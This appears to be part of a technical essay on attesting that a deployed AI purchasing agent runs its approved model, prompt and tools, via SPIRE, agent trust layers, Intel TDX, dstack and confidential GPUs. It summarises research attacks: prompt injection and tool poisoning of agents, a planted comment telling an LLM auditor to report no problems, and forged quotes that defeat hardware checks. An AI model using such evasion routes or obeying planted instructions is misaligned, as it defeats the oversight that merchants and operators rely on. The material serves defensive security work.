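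However, the check covers only the image, so it won't detect changes to a prompt that the program loads from a database. It runs when the program asks for a certificate and doesn't cover what the program does with the certificate afterward. The merchant sees only the certificate and the name in it. The entry stays on the contractor's server, so the merchant cannot tell whether the entry required a hash or only a certain user account.

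Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) applies SPIRE to AI agents. Agents that use A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, publish an "Agent Card" listing their skills. Red Hat's project signs the card with a key from SPIRE and checks that the program serving it runs under the expected service account, a name that an administrator assigns. This stops a stranger's program from posing as the payment agent. Red Hat says the check would still pass if an attacker put an altered card into a genuine program during the company's build, and the team is exploring build-time signatures to fix this. The approval rule is in the prompt, not on the card, so deleting it would not affect either signature.

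SPIRE also relies on SPIFFE's assumption that the hardware and its operators are trustworthy, which suits a single company better than two companies doing business. An attacker who takes over a helper can obtain every identity that the helper manages, though not those of programs on other machines, and one who takes over the server can create any identity in the company's domain. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that an intruder with full control of a machine can collect the identities of the other programs on it, but has not seen anyone do this in a real attack. The assumption is reasonable for a bank protecting its payroll database, because the bank has no reason to deceive itself. In the laptop example, the operator is the contractor, which writes its own entries, so the other company has to trust it.

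### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain extend the check to the parts that determine an AI agent's behavior. Their design, ATI, has five layers. One confirms that the sender holds its key, and another that a recognized organization issued its certificate. A third compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the approved versions. Nguyen and Husain call this attestation, though it involves no hardware. The policy layer inspects every database call and, for example, refuses writes to another organization's records. The last layer keeps a signed log but doesn't block anything.

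They switched on the four blocking layers one after another and reran their 14 attacks each time. With no defense, 43% of attacks failed. The failure rate rose to 49% with key checks, 61% with certificate checks, 76% with the comparison of model, tools and prompt, and 84% with the database rules. The comparison stopped every swapped model (up from none), every edited prompt and every attempt to plant a poisoned search tool, though about four-fifths of the tool attacks had already failed because the models refused to cooperate. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the layers on (92%) as off (91%).

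The overall average depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because most of the 14 have a layer designed to stop them. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the baseline and the deciding step and inferred the rest. For the other 11, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judge models were also among the agents under test. Success rates for attacks that no layer addressed moved by 10 to 25 points between runs, which they treat as noise. A jump from 0% to 100% is far outside that noise, but it is also to be expected from a program that compares two values it already has in memory. Comparing the model and tools took 0.2 microseconds, while checking the signature and certificate took 151.

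The testbed behind these results runs everything in one process. The check covers the agent that is about to answer a request, and that agent's own organization makes the comparison. Nguyen and Husain point out that signing the result would be pointless because no untrusted party takes the measurement. The testbed therefore doesn't test whether one company can rely on another's data.

The software package that Nguyen and Husain released separately addresses the merchant's problem. With every request, the caller's host sends a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiver compares it with the approved values in the agent's token. In October 2026, they reviewed several open-source tools for governing agents and found none that lets an outside organization make this check. But they ran none of the 14 attacks against the package, so the 100% figure does not apply to it.

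The package lets an organization leave the approved configuration out of the token, in which case there is nothing to compare the host's report against. If the contractor issues its own tokens, it can approve a prompt that omits the spending rule and then report that prompt truthfully. A school could prevent this by issuing the tokens itself, but it would still depend on the contractor's host for the report.

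### The four orders again

The table applies these checks to the four situations behind the order for sixty laptops. It assumes the school controls the approved values, so the contractor cannot approve its own changes.

| Situation | Output tests | SPIRE entry with an image hash | Host's report on model, tools and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Reveal it if a trial order exceeds $20,000 | Blocks it if the prompt is inside the image | Reveals it if the host is honest |
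| Cheaper model | Reveal it if quality drops far enough | Blocks it if the entry also fixes the model's name | Reveals it if the host is honest |
| Hijacked host | Miss it: the agent still answers normally | Misses it | Misses it: the intruder can write the report |
| Unrecorded update | Raise no alarm | Blocks it | Reveals it only if the report includes a hash of the tool's code |

An intruder who hijacks the host can defeat all three checks, even when the school sets the approved values. The intruder leaves the agent running to answer the trial orders and signs the fraudulent order with the agent's key. The results in the SPIRE column also hold only if the contractor has not tampered with the server or the helper. Under these conditions, SPIRE is best at stopping the only harmless order of the four, because repairing a tool changes the image.

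The report can reveal the edited prompt or the cheaper model only if the contractor is honest. A contractor that changed the model by accident, or whose employee changed it without permission, would presumably send the report unaltered.

### Why a host cannot vouch for itself

A changed agent can copy its registered hashes into a signed statement, and a dishonest host can do the same even when the merchant sends a nonce *n*. An honest host computes *m* = H(running prompt) and returns *m*, *n* and Sign(*sk*_host, (*m*, *n*)). A dishonest host uses *h*_prompt from the registration record in place of *m*. An honest host running the registered prompt would send the same reply, so the merchant cannot tell the two hosts apart.

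Adding more software does not solve this problem. The contractor could install a second program that hashes the reporting program and signs the result, but the merchant would then have to trust the second program, which the contractor can also replace. The same holds for a check inside the operating system, which whoever administers the machine can change. Security monitors have a milder form of the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that tools running on top of an operating system cannot detect a compromise of the system beneath them. A chain of checks helps only if it ends in something the operator cannot alter, such as a signing key built into the processor, which is the starting point for hardware attestation.

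Amazon, which is independent of the contractor, supplies a document that can show the SPIRE server which rented machine is calling. The document does not describe the software that the contractor has put on that machine.

Some designs protect the report from the agent instead of from the operator. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have the software that hosts the agent sign each output. The language model never holds the key and cannot fill in the signed fields. If a planted instruction on a web page misleads the agent, the record still shows which bytes the host released and when. The design also ties the evidence to one particular reply, which the merchant needs in any case. In a test on one computer, with several services and a local model, it added about 42 milliseconds to a task that took 771. Liu and Yu assume a faithful host,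 and state that without one the evidence no longer reflects what the agent produced.

A report from the host can still be worth collecting. In many business relationships both sides intend to be honest, and the more likely problem is an outdated configuration, a careless update or a service that quietly fell back to another model. A truthful report catches these problems and adds only a fraction of a millisecond per request. A signed report can also provide evidence against a dishonest contractor. If the school later finds the edited prompt in a backup, and the merchant has a signed statement from that day giving the original hash, they can show that the statement was false.

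The merchant should keep its own copy of each report. Nguyen and Husain chain their log entries together by hash, which reveals edits in the middle, but their check does not detect entries deleted from the end. An organization that holds the signing key could also write a new log from scratch. But keeping copies does little against an intruder on a hijacked host, who signs in the contractor's name and has no reputation to lose.

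## How hardware attestation links a running agent to its record

Hardware attestation moves the measuring and signing from the contractor's software into the processor. The contractor still owns the machine and decides what runs on it, but the processor signs its reports with a key that the contractor cannot read and that the processor's manufacturer vouches for.

### From launch to signed report

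*Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two families of TEE. Process-based TEEs, such as Intel SGX, protect a single program without requiring trust in the operating system. VM-based TEEs, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The purchasing agent is easier to run in a VM-based TEE because its program and libraries work there unchanged, but the merchant then has to trust the operating system inside the virtual machine as well as the agent.

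On a processor with TDX, the process goes like this:

1. The contractor's *hypervisor*, the program that runs virtual machines on the host, starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold.
2. The processor hashes the first software that goes into the machine. Each piece of software then hashes the next one before starting it.
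3. The merchant sends a nonce *n*.
4. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the agent's public key together with *n* and passes the result to the processor, which accepts 64 bytes of the caller's choice.
5. The processor's trusted components sign the measurements and those 64 bytes together. Intel calls the signed report a *quote*.
6. The merchant checks the quote.

The hashes from step 2 have to be somewhere that later software cannot rewrite them. TDX keeps them in registers that software can extend but never reset. Extending a register with an item *x* replaces its value *r* with

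*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ H(*x*)).

The final value depends on every item and their order. An altered program cannot remove its own hash, because the software before it recorded the hash before the altered program started. The altered program can add entries, but no one knows how to choose entries that would return the register to the expected value.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the internet standards body IETF, calls this layered attestation and names the parties involved. The *attester*, here the virtual machine, produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* appraises that evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make its decision. An *endorser*, here Intel, vouches for the hardware, and a *reference value provider* supplies the expected measurements, which for the purchasing agent come from the registration record.

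Let *M* be the measurements in the quote and *d* the 64 bytes. The verifier then makes the three checks of remote attestation, with the agent's key added to the last:

1. The quote's signature leads through a chain of certificates to Intel.
2. *M* = *M*_ref, the reference value.
3. *d* = H(*pk* ‖ *n*), where *pk* is the public key in the registration record and *n* is the nonce the merchant just sent.

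The merchant then checks the signature on the order with *pk*, as it would for any registered agent.

A merchant can verify the evidence itself or leave that to a specialist. In the background-check model of Birkholz and colleagues, the merchant forwards the evidence to a verifier and receives a result. In the passport model, the agent gets a result from the verifier in advance and shows it to each merchant. The passport model suits a small shop with no software for reading quotes. However, the evidence does not include the shop's own nonce, so the shop has to decide how old a result it will accept.

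### Tying the report to the registered key

zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, explains why the public key has to be in the 64 bytes. Without it, the contractor could copy a genuine quote from an intact agent and present it next to a different key, and the merchant would wrongly conclude that the intact agent held that key.

But the processor signs whatever bytes it receives. A program could generate a key pair on the contractor's laptop, copy the public key into the virtual machine and request a quote that contains it. The quote therefore shows that the private key is inside the virtual machine only if the measured software generates or receives its keys securely and has no way to export them. Whoever approves the reference value has to check the code for this.

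When the virtual machine restarts, it loses its memory, and if it then generates a new key, that key will not match the one in the registration record.

One solution is for the processor to derive the same key again. In Arca, the processor combines a secret built into the chip with the measurement of the software, so the same software on the same chip always gets the same key, and nobody has to store it. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) object in *Dstack* that this ties an application's data to a single machine, and that nobody can replace the built-in secret if it leaks. The agent would also get a new key whenever its measurement changed, even if the only change was a repair to the price-list tool.

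The other solution is a key service that holds the registered private key and releases it only to software with the expected measurement. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes such an exchange. The key service sends a nonce and its own public key. Software in the virtual machine, which has a temporary key pair, requests a report whose custom bytes are a hash of the temporary public key, the nonce and a measurement. If the report passes, the service encrypts the secrets to the temporary key, so only the software that requested the report can read them. Birkholz and colleagues list a similar use, in which a manufacturer releases the key for a machine learning model only after the customer's device passes attestation.

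With key release, an ordinary signature can show that approved software made it, provided that the key service gives the registered key only to approved software and the software never lets the key out. The merchant doesn't have to read an attestation quote, but it does have to trust the key service and whoever decides which software is approved. If the contractor alone decides, the merchant is again relying on the contractor's word.

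### How dstack builds the chain

dstack, the system that Zhou and colleagues describe, is open-source software from Phala Network for running ordinary containers in confidential virtual machines. Its threat model treats an application's developers and administrators as possible adversaries, which fits the contractor. The software records the following measurements on Intel TDX:

| Register | What it records |
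|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware, which Intel's TDX module measures at creation |
| RTMR0 | The configuration of the virtual hardware |
| RTMR1 | The kernel, the core of the operating system |
| RTMR2 | The root file system, which holds the rest of the operating system |
| RTMR3 | The application, including a hash of its configuration file |

The first four registers identify dstack's operating system, and RTMR3 identifies what runs on it. Because the operating system is open source and anyone can rebuild it exactly, a merchant can compute the values those four registers should hold on an ordinary computer, with a tool from dstack. Which register holds which measurement depends on the cloud provider. On Google Cloud, according to Phala, the kernel's measurement goes into RTMR0, and the verifier also checks a second quote, from a virtual security chip, that contains a hash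 of the Intel quote.

The configuration file names the agent's container images, and if it does so by hash, RTMR3 also covers the program code and any prompt inside them. Phala points out that this shows which images ran but not which source code they came from. dstack can link an image to its source by building it inside one of its own confidential virtual machines from an exact snapshot of the source and attesting to the result.

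The measurement omits some settings. The configuration file lists the names of the environment variables that the application may receive, but their values arrive separately in encrypted form. An application can also read an optional user configuration file. The startup events that zkSecurity lists for RTMR3 include neither the values nor that file. If the contractor loads the approval rule or its $20,000 limit from either source, the contractor can change that setting and every register will still match.

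#### The key service and the list of approved versions

During startup, dstack writes the configuration hash into RTMR3 before requesting the application's keys. The key service runs on several machines, each in its own TEE, and derives every application's keys from one root key and the application's identifier. In the simpler version, every machine has a copy of the root key, while in the other, the machines hold shares of it, so an attacker who compromises fewer than a set number of machines learns nothing about the key.

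The service learns which versions to accept from a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain. (A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together.) Each application has its own contract, which lists the approved hashes and sets the rules for adding one. For the repaired price-list tool, the steps would be:

1. The contractor publishes the new version and submits its hash to the contract.
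2. The people named in the contract, such as a school official and an outside reviewer, sign their approval on the blockchain.
3. When enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
4. The key service reads the updated list and releases keys to virtual machines running the new version.

An update does not change the application's identifier, so the repaired agent receives the same key and its registration record can keep the same *pk*. The merchant therefore cannot tell from the signature alone which approved version signed the order, and needs the quote for that. Zhou and colleagues let each application set its own approval rules, so the merchant or its verifier should check whose signatures are required for approval.

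#### Following the chain from the outside

Zhou and colleagues show how an outsider can confirm that a key came from inside a TEE. They start from a smart contract that has a public address and governs the whole system.

1. This contract records the approved hash of the key service's software and a quote from the first machine that ran it. The outsider compares both with the published source code. The first machine checks any others before they join.
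2. The key service checks the quote of the *gateway*, a relay in its own TEE through which outside traffic reaches the applications. The outsider can repeat this check.
3. The application's developer registers its hash in the application's own contract. The key service compares the running application's quote with that hash and, if they match, issues keys and a certificate.
4. The gateway accepts the application if its certificate leads back to the same root certificate.
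5. The outsider asks the application for a fresh quote that contains its public key.

An ordinary web browser can use the gateway without reading any quotes, but its user relies on checks that the gateway and the key service made. A merchant accepting a $48,000 order would do better to check the application's quote on its own computer. Phala warns that a check run inside the confidential virtual machine offers no security guarantee.

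As part of that check, the merchant replays the log. The quote contains only the final value of RTMR3, so the application also sends a list of the events that led to it. The merchant feeds these events through the extension formula and compares the result with the quote. If they agree, the list is genuine and the merchant can read the configuration hash from it. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026) describes a shorter method, in which the hypervisor writes the configuration hash into a field of the quote before the virtual machine starts. Software inside the machine cannot change this field, but the hypervisor belongs to the contractor, who could write a false value. According to zkSecurity, dstack's operating system guards against this by hashing the actual configuration and stopping if the two hashes differ. The shorter method is only safe if the merchant also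 confirms from the other registers that the operating system is dstack's own.

Two zkSecurity consultants audited parts of dstack in May and June 2025. They found, among other things, that the production image contained the QEMU guest agent, which lets a host send commands to a virtual machine. Phala addressed the findings in a later release. Before that release, a merchant comparing hashes would have found a match, because the approved image itself contained the guest agent.

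Phala also publishes a tutorial for listing agents in ERC-8004, a registry standard for the Ethereum blockchain, and recommends there that agents back their signatures with attestation. But the developer in the tutorial logs in to a code editor inside the running virtual machine and starts the agent by hand. The startup measurement would cover the editor's environment but not the agent, which anyone with the password could change. A serious deployment would put the agent in the container image.

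### Model weights and graphics processors

Weights are often too large to ship inside a container image, so the program that runs the model reads them from a disk after the virtual machine has started. The startup measurement therefore doesn't cover them, and the program has to measure them itself. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server that hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the attestation evidence. The verifier trusts this hash because the quote shows which server software computed it, and the verifier can read that software's source code.

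*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model weights once at startup, because hashing many gigabytes for every request would be slow. Each later report includes that hash and a new nonce from the verifier. Another report ties the model, the input and the system prompt to one particular output.

The program also has to use the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashes a file and then opens the file again to load the model, the host could swap the file in between. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids this by reading the weights into protected memory once, hashing them there and building the model from the same copy. If the model's owner wants to keep the weights from the contractor, the owner can use the procedure in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The TEE first proves which software it started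 and that its public key was generated inside. The owner then sends the weights encrypted to that TEE, which aborts if their hash is wrong.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory the main processor's TEE does not protect. NVIDIA's recent data center GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to them. The GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic with the main processor, and produces its own attestation report under NVIDIA's certificate. Birkholz and colleagues call a system like this a composite device, in which one attester collects the evidence of the others. The main processor's quote and the GPU's report still need to be linked, or the contractor could pair a genuine quote with a report from a GPU that is doing something else. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) link them in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* by including a hash of the GPU's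 report among the custom bytes that the main processor signs.

Estimates of how much confidential mode slows inference vary widely. Bodea and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a GPU from 2022, at a light load of one request per second. Throughput was less than 3% lower than on an ordinary virtual machine, and the wait for the first token (a word or part of one) rose from about 23 to 32 milliseconds.

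Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used heavier loads in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* and found larger slowdowns. Throughput fell 15% for Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower figure.) The first token took 22% and 28% longer, respectively. They suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity for similar systems.

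Much of the slowdown from confidential mode may be avoidable. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the same models on the same newer B200 hardware with confidential mode on and off. In the worst configurations, standard software ran 30–40% slower in confidential mode, but well-configured software lost only 1–3% of its performance. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training slowed more, by 10–13%.

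They traced much of the slowdown to the encrypted channel that carries commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and software may send well over a hundred of them to produce one token per user. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a single command, the factor fell to 1.04. Wang and colleagues did not look for the source of the slowdown they measured, so it isn't clear how much of it could be removed by tuning on an H100.

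### Several agents in one virtual machine

The school might want one agent to collect staff requests, another to compare prices and a third to place orders. If each agent has its own confidential virtual machine, each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500. Bodea and colleagues built Omega to put many agents in one virtual machine. Its lower layer, the *Trusted Agent Platform*, isolates the agents from one another and connects them to confidential GPUs.

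Omega uses three of the privilege levels that AMD's processors provide inside a virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the highest level and records what the machine loads as it starts. The platform and the *orchestrator*, which launches agents and passes on their messages, run at the middle level. The agents and the model run at the lowest level and cannot read the memory of the software above them.

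Attesting everything for every action would be slow, so Omega attests the platform once and each task separately. To attest the platform, the user sends a nonce and receives a report containing the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of a key for encrypting later messages. For each task, Omega then hashes the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with a new nonce and the stored hashes of the agent's code, its model and any LoRA (a small set of extra weights that adapts a model). The user learns which agent and model produced the result.

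In Bodea and colleagues' tests of Omega, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, or about 25 seconds in all. Attesting the input and output of each task added about 0.2 seconds. They also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that a valid report implies that a genuine Omega instance computed the result. The proof holds even if an attacker controls the network, but it assumes that the hardware's attestation and the connection to Omega's registry of agents are sound.

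The prototype doesn't yet use the privilege levels in the design, and the researchers evaluated it without the measured startup. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes, which is believable given how rarely the agents make calls that require a switch. They have not yet tested the isolation between agents in a running system.

Omega's orchestrator also enforces written policies on every tool call, which makes a policy a better place than the prompt for the school's approval rule. Policies can compare a tool's arguments with a number and require a person's permission, so one could allow orders up to $20,000 and require a staff member's approval for anything larger. The rule would hold even if a small model overlooked it. Bodea and colleagues tested policies against five kinds of attack in which planted instructions misled an agent running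 GPT-OSS-120B. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time without policies and never with them. However, the researchers wrote each policy with its attack in mind, and for one kind of attack the defense was to ask the user. The agent made the correct tool call in 81% of the attacked tasks, compared with 99% without an attack.

Agents on different companies' machines have to attest to each other. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which uses blockchain records to tie each agent's identity to its TEE and lets agents on Intel and AMD processors check one another. External tools and services are still a weak point. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, models them as outside the trusted boundary even when every agent runs in a TEE.

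### Checking the order for sixty laptops

Suppose the contractor runs the purchasing agent under dstack, with the model on a confidential GPU in the same machine. The container images hold the program, the prompt, the tools and the expected hash of the weights. The registration record holds the configuration hash, the weights' hash and the public key *pk* that the key service derived for this application. The school has to approve any addition to the contract's list.

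When the agent wants to place an order *m*, the merchant sends a nonce *n*. The agent signs *m* with its registered key and requests a quote with

*d* = H(*pk* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*m*)).

The agent sends the order, the signature, the quote, the event log and the GPU's report. The merchant checks the certificates from Intel and NVIDIA, compares the operating system's measurements with the published ones, and replays the log. It also compares the configuration and weights with the registration record and recomputes *d*. Including H(*m*) ties the evidence to this order only.

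*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tests this kind of binding on a simulated security chip, with a made-up hash in place of the model's. The verifier accepted a fresh quote, flagged a changed model measurement, and treated a replayed quote as expired. It also rejected a genuine quote attached to a forged record of what the agent had done. Because the chip and the hash were not real, the test shows only that the protocol works as intended.

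The key service is the first check to stop the edited prompt. Deleting the approval rule changes the container image, then the configuration hash, and finally RTMR3. The new hash is not on the contract's list, so the service refuses to release the key and the edited agent cannot sign as the registered one. If the contractor gives it a different key, the signature does not match *pk*. The contractor could also keep an intact copy running to supply good quotes, but that copy holds the registered key and signs only orders it drafted itself, so the edited agent's order would still lack a valid signature.

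A contractor who swaps in a cheaper model gets further, because dstack hands out the application's keys before it starts the containers, so the agent has its key before any program reads the weights. If the contractor has replaced the file on the disk, the model server hashes it and stops when the result differs from the hash in the image. If the server only reported the hash, the merchant would have to notice that it differs from the record. If the server did neither, the merchant would receive a valid quote for an agent running the wrong model. The contractor could instead put the cheaper model's hash into the image, but this changes the configuration hash, and the key service refuses to release the keys. None of these checks covers a model that another company runs behind an API.

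An intruder who hijacks the host controls the contractor's operating system and hypervisor but cannot read the virtual machine's memory, and the intruder's own programs have the wrong measurement and get no key. An order to another address would therefore fail the ordinary signature check. Resending an old order also fails, because its quote contains an old nonce. The intruder can still shut the agent down or block its messages. This result assumes that the TEE is not compromised and that the intruder hasn't exploited a flaw in the agent's program after launch.

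The unrecorded update fails at the same step as the edited prompt, because repairing the tool also changes the configuration hash. The contractor would find out when the new version started without its key, before any merchant turned down an order. Once the school approved the new hash and the registry updated the record, the repaired agent could order the sixty laptops under its old key.

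## What hardware attestation does not prove

### Changes after launch

The merchant gets a new quote with every order, but most of the quote's contents are old. The measurements were taken at startup, possibly weeks earlier, except for any that software has since added to the registers. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the purchasing agent's program and alters it in memory, the registers keep their values, so the next quote combines a fresh nonce with the hashes of the unaltered program.

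Agents are more exposed to this problem than most software because they take in new material as they work, such as fetched prompts, downloaded tools and their own notes.

One remedy is for the program to measure each fetched prompt *p* before using it, by extending RTMR3 with H(*p*) and adding an entry to the event log. If the contractor later supplies a prompt without the approval rule, the merchant will find the new hash when it replays the log. The merchant then has to judge a growing list instead of checking one expected value, so it needs a rule, such as accepting any prompt whose hash the school has signed. The register also holds only what the program records, so an intruder who already controls the program can load the next prompt without recording it.

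Linux can do the recording below the application, in the kernel. As programs run or open files, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes the ones a policy selects. It extends the hashes into a register of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs its register values with a key that never leaves it. Keylime, an open-source project, checks these records across many machines. According to *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa et al., 2026), a Keylime helper on each machine collects IMA's list of hashes and a signed TPM quote, a registrar confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, and a verifier checks the evidence and sends out a revocation notice if a machine fails.

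Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail the check. The contractor's unrecorded repair causes the same problem, but an ordinary server has far more files that change. Ruffin and colleagues also found five ways for an attacker to evade IMA's detection. Policies that adjust automatically reduce both problems, but the checking still depends on constant online monitoring. Since IMA works on files, it would not detect a prompt that arrives over the network and stays in memory.

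PRA-TLS addresses a gap in process-based TEEs such as Intel SGX. Attestation there covers the protected program, called an enclave, but not the ordinary program that calls it. If the purchasing agent kept only its signing code in an enclave, a changed agent could still get a signature from the genuine enclave, and the enclave's report would still be valid. Sasaki and colleagues add a background program that hashes the calling application's code each time it invokes the enclave, and the enclave proceeds only if the hash is the expected one. This adds to what must be trusted, because PRA-TLS assumes that nobody can modify the Linux kernel after startup, and the contractor who administers that kernel is the person best placed to try to modify it.

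A TEE prevents the host from editing the agent's memory, but the host can still stop the agent and restart it from an older saved state, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes as a rollback attack. Suppose the agent records its spending against a yearly budget of $60,000. If the contractor restores that morning's copy of the disk after the $48,000 order, the agent has its whole budget again, and every measurement still matches. The survey points to systems such as ROTE and Narrator, in which enclaves on several machines jointly keep a counter that exposes an outdated copy. It also cites research showing that attempts to use a blockchain for the same purpose are often flawed. For a single purchasing agent, it would be simpler for the school to keep the running total.

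### Private code

The merchant cannot tell from a matching hash what the code does. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it exactly (a *reproducible build*), as with dstack's operating system, outsiders can read the code and judge it. But a contractor that sells purchasing agents may not want to publish its program and prompts. According to *$\pi$Creds* (2026), even Apple publishes only part of the security-critical source code of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests in the cloud.

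Several recent designs put the auditor inside a TEE. In *$\pi$Creds*, the contractor would send its code to a language model running there, and the TEE would return a credential of the form

(audit, H(code), attestation).

The merchant would later request a quote from the running agent and accept the audit only if the hash in the quote equals H(code). The code stays private, and the audit applies to the agent placing the order.

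In practice the auditor reads source code, while the processor measures the program built from it, so the two hashes differ. *Attestable Audit* links them with two certificates. A build inside one TEE, like dstack's, certifies that a given source produced a given program. An audit inside another TEE certifies that the same source passed checks, which can include fuzzing (running the program on many generated inputs), static analysis, review by an AI model and formal proofs. Both certificates contain the hash of the source, so the merchant can connect the audit to the running program without seeing either.

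The weak point is the auditor's judgment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* favors language models as auditors because they can assess open-ended properties, such as whether code has unsafe dependencies. But it leaves open how well they would detect a backdoor in code written to pass an audit. The contractor could also add a comment telling the model to report no problems. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), which also describes an auditor in a TEE, acknowledges this risk. Its signed transcript of the audit starts from a hash of the files, so the contractor would have to plant the instruction before the audit began, and the instruction would then appear in the transcript. That may help settle a dispute afterward, but a merchant who sees only the verdict would still accept the order. *$\pi$Creds* adds that an attack on the auditing model could make it leak the private code.

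Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest a public program that wraps a private agent. The wrapper, *f*, contains a *guardrail*, which checks what goes into and comes out of the agent. The TEE measures *f*, whose source anyone can read, but not the agent that *f* then loads. For each request *x*, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, and the signed report includes H(*x*, *r*), where *r* is the response.

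They tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, running in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and calling GPT-5.1 over the network. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a fact-checking tool. In simulated attacks, they changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the response 100 times, and every change made verification fail.

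| Step | Ordinary server | In the enclave | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response to a safety test question | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Producing each report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. The enclave also needed a larger machine, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent. That is 18.5 times the price, but only about $140 a month, which would be a small expense for a business that handles $48,000 orders.

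Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe text, and 41% of its warnings were about safe text. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practice on a private copy until something gets past it. The private agent runs inside the same enclave, so if a flaw in the wrapper let the agent execute commands, it could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to material that cannot execute, such as prompts.

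A public wrapper could also enforce the school's approval rule, much as a policy in Omega would. The merchant could read the wrapper while the contractor kept its prompt private. The wrapper would need to keep a running total of related orders, and that total would have to survive a rollback. Otherwise the agent could avoid the rule by buying the sixty laptops in three orders of $16,000.

### Attacks on the hardware

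All of this assumes that only a genuine TEE can produce a valid quote, which is not always true. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used physical access to Intel servers with a fully trusted, up-to-date status to extract the keys on which attestation depends. They could then sign a report about any software, running on any computer, with no TEE protecting it. They spent less than $1,000 on equipment, mostly secondhand parts, while earlier work had put the equipment cost of such an attack at around $170,000.

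Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation while running workloads on unprotected hardware by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. Bodea and colleagues include the hash of the GPU's report in the processor's quote, but this would not stop the attack, because an attacker who can forge the quote can put any hash in it. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors.

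SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both published advisories. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the DDR5 attack and Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, to a design choice in current server processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Intel's older consumer chips varied the encrypted result on every write, but that protection was slow and covered far less memory.

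The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer, who worries about hackers rather than the cloud company's technicians. It suits the purchasing agent poorly if the contractor keeps the server in its own office. Chuang and colleagues report that their attack breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack. A contractor able to forge quotes could send the key service a quote with the registered measurements, receive the registered key and use it in an edited agent. The merchant would find a valid signature and a convincing quote. Few contractors would go to that trouble to avoid an approval rule, but it might be worthwhile for someone whose servers handle thousands of orders.

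Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An attestation report normally includes the firmware version so that a verifier can reject machines without the latest fixes. This check is little help once the root secret has leaked, because the key for each firmware version comes from that secret. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host read and write the protected memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge attestation reports, and it worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. These software attacks are more serious for the vendors than TEE.fail because the vendors sell protection from a malicious host.

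Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the attestation protocol would not prevent a chipmaker from cooperating with a spy agency to issue valid reports for a fake TEE. This may be a realistic concern for a foreign ministry, though it is a remote one for a school buying laptops.

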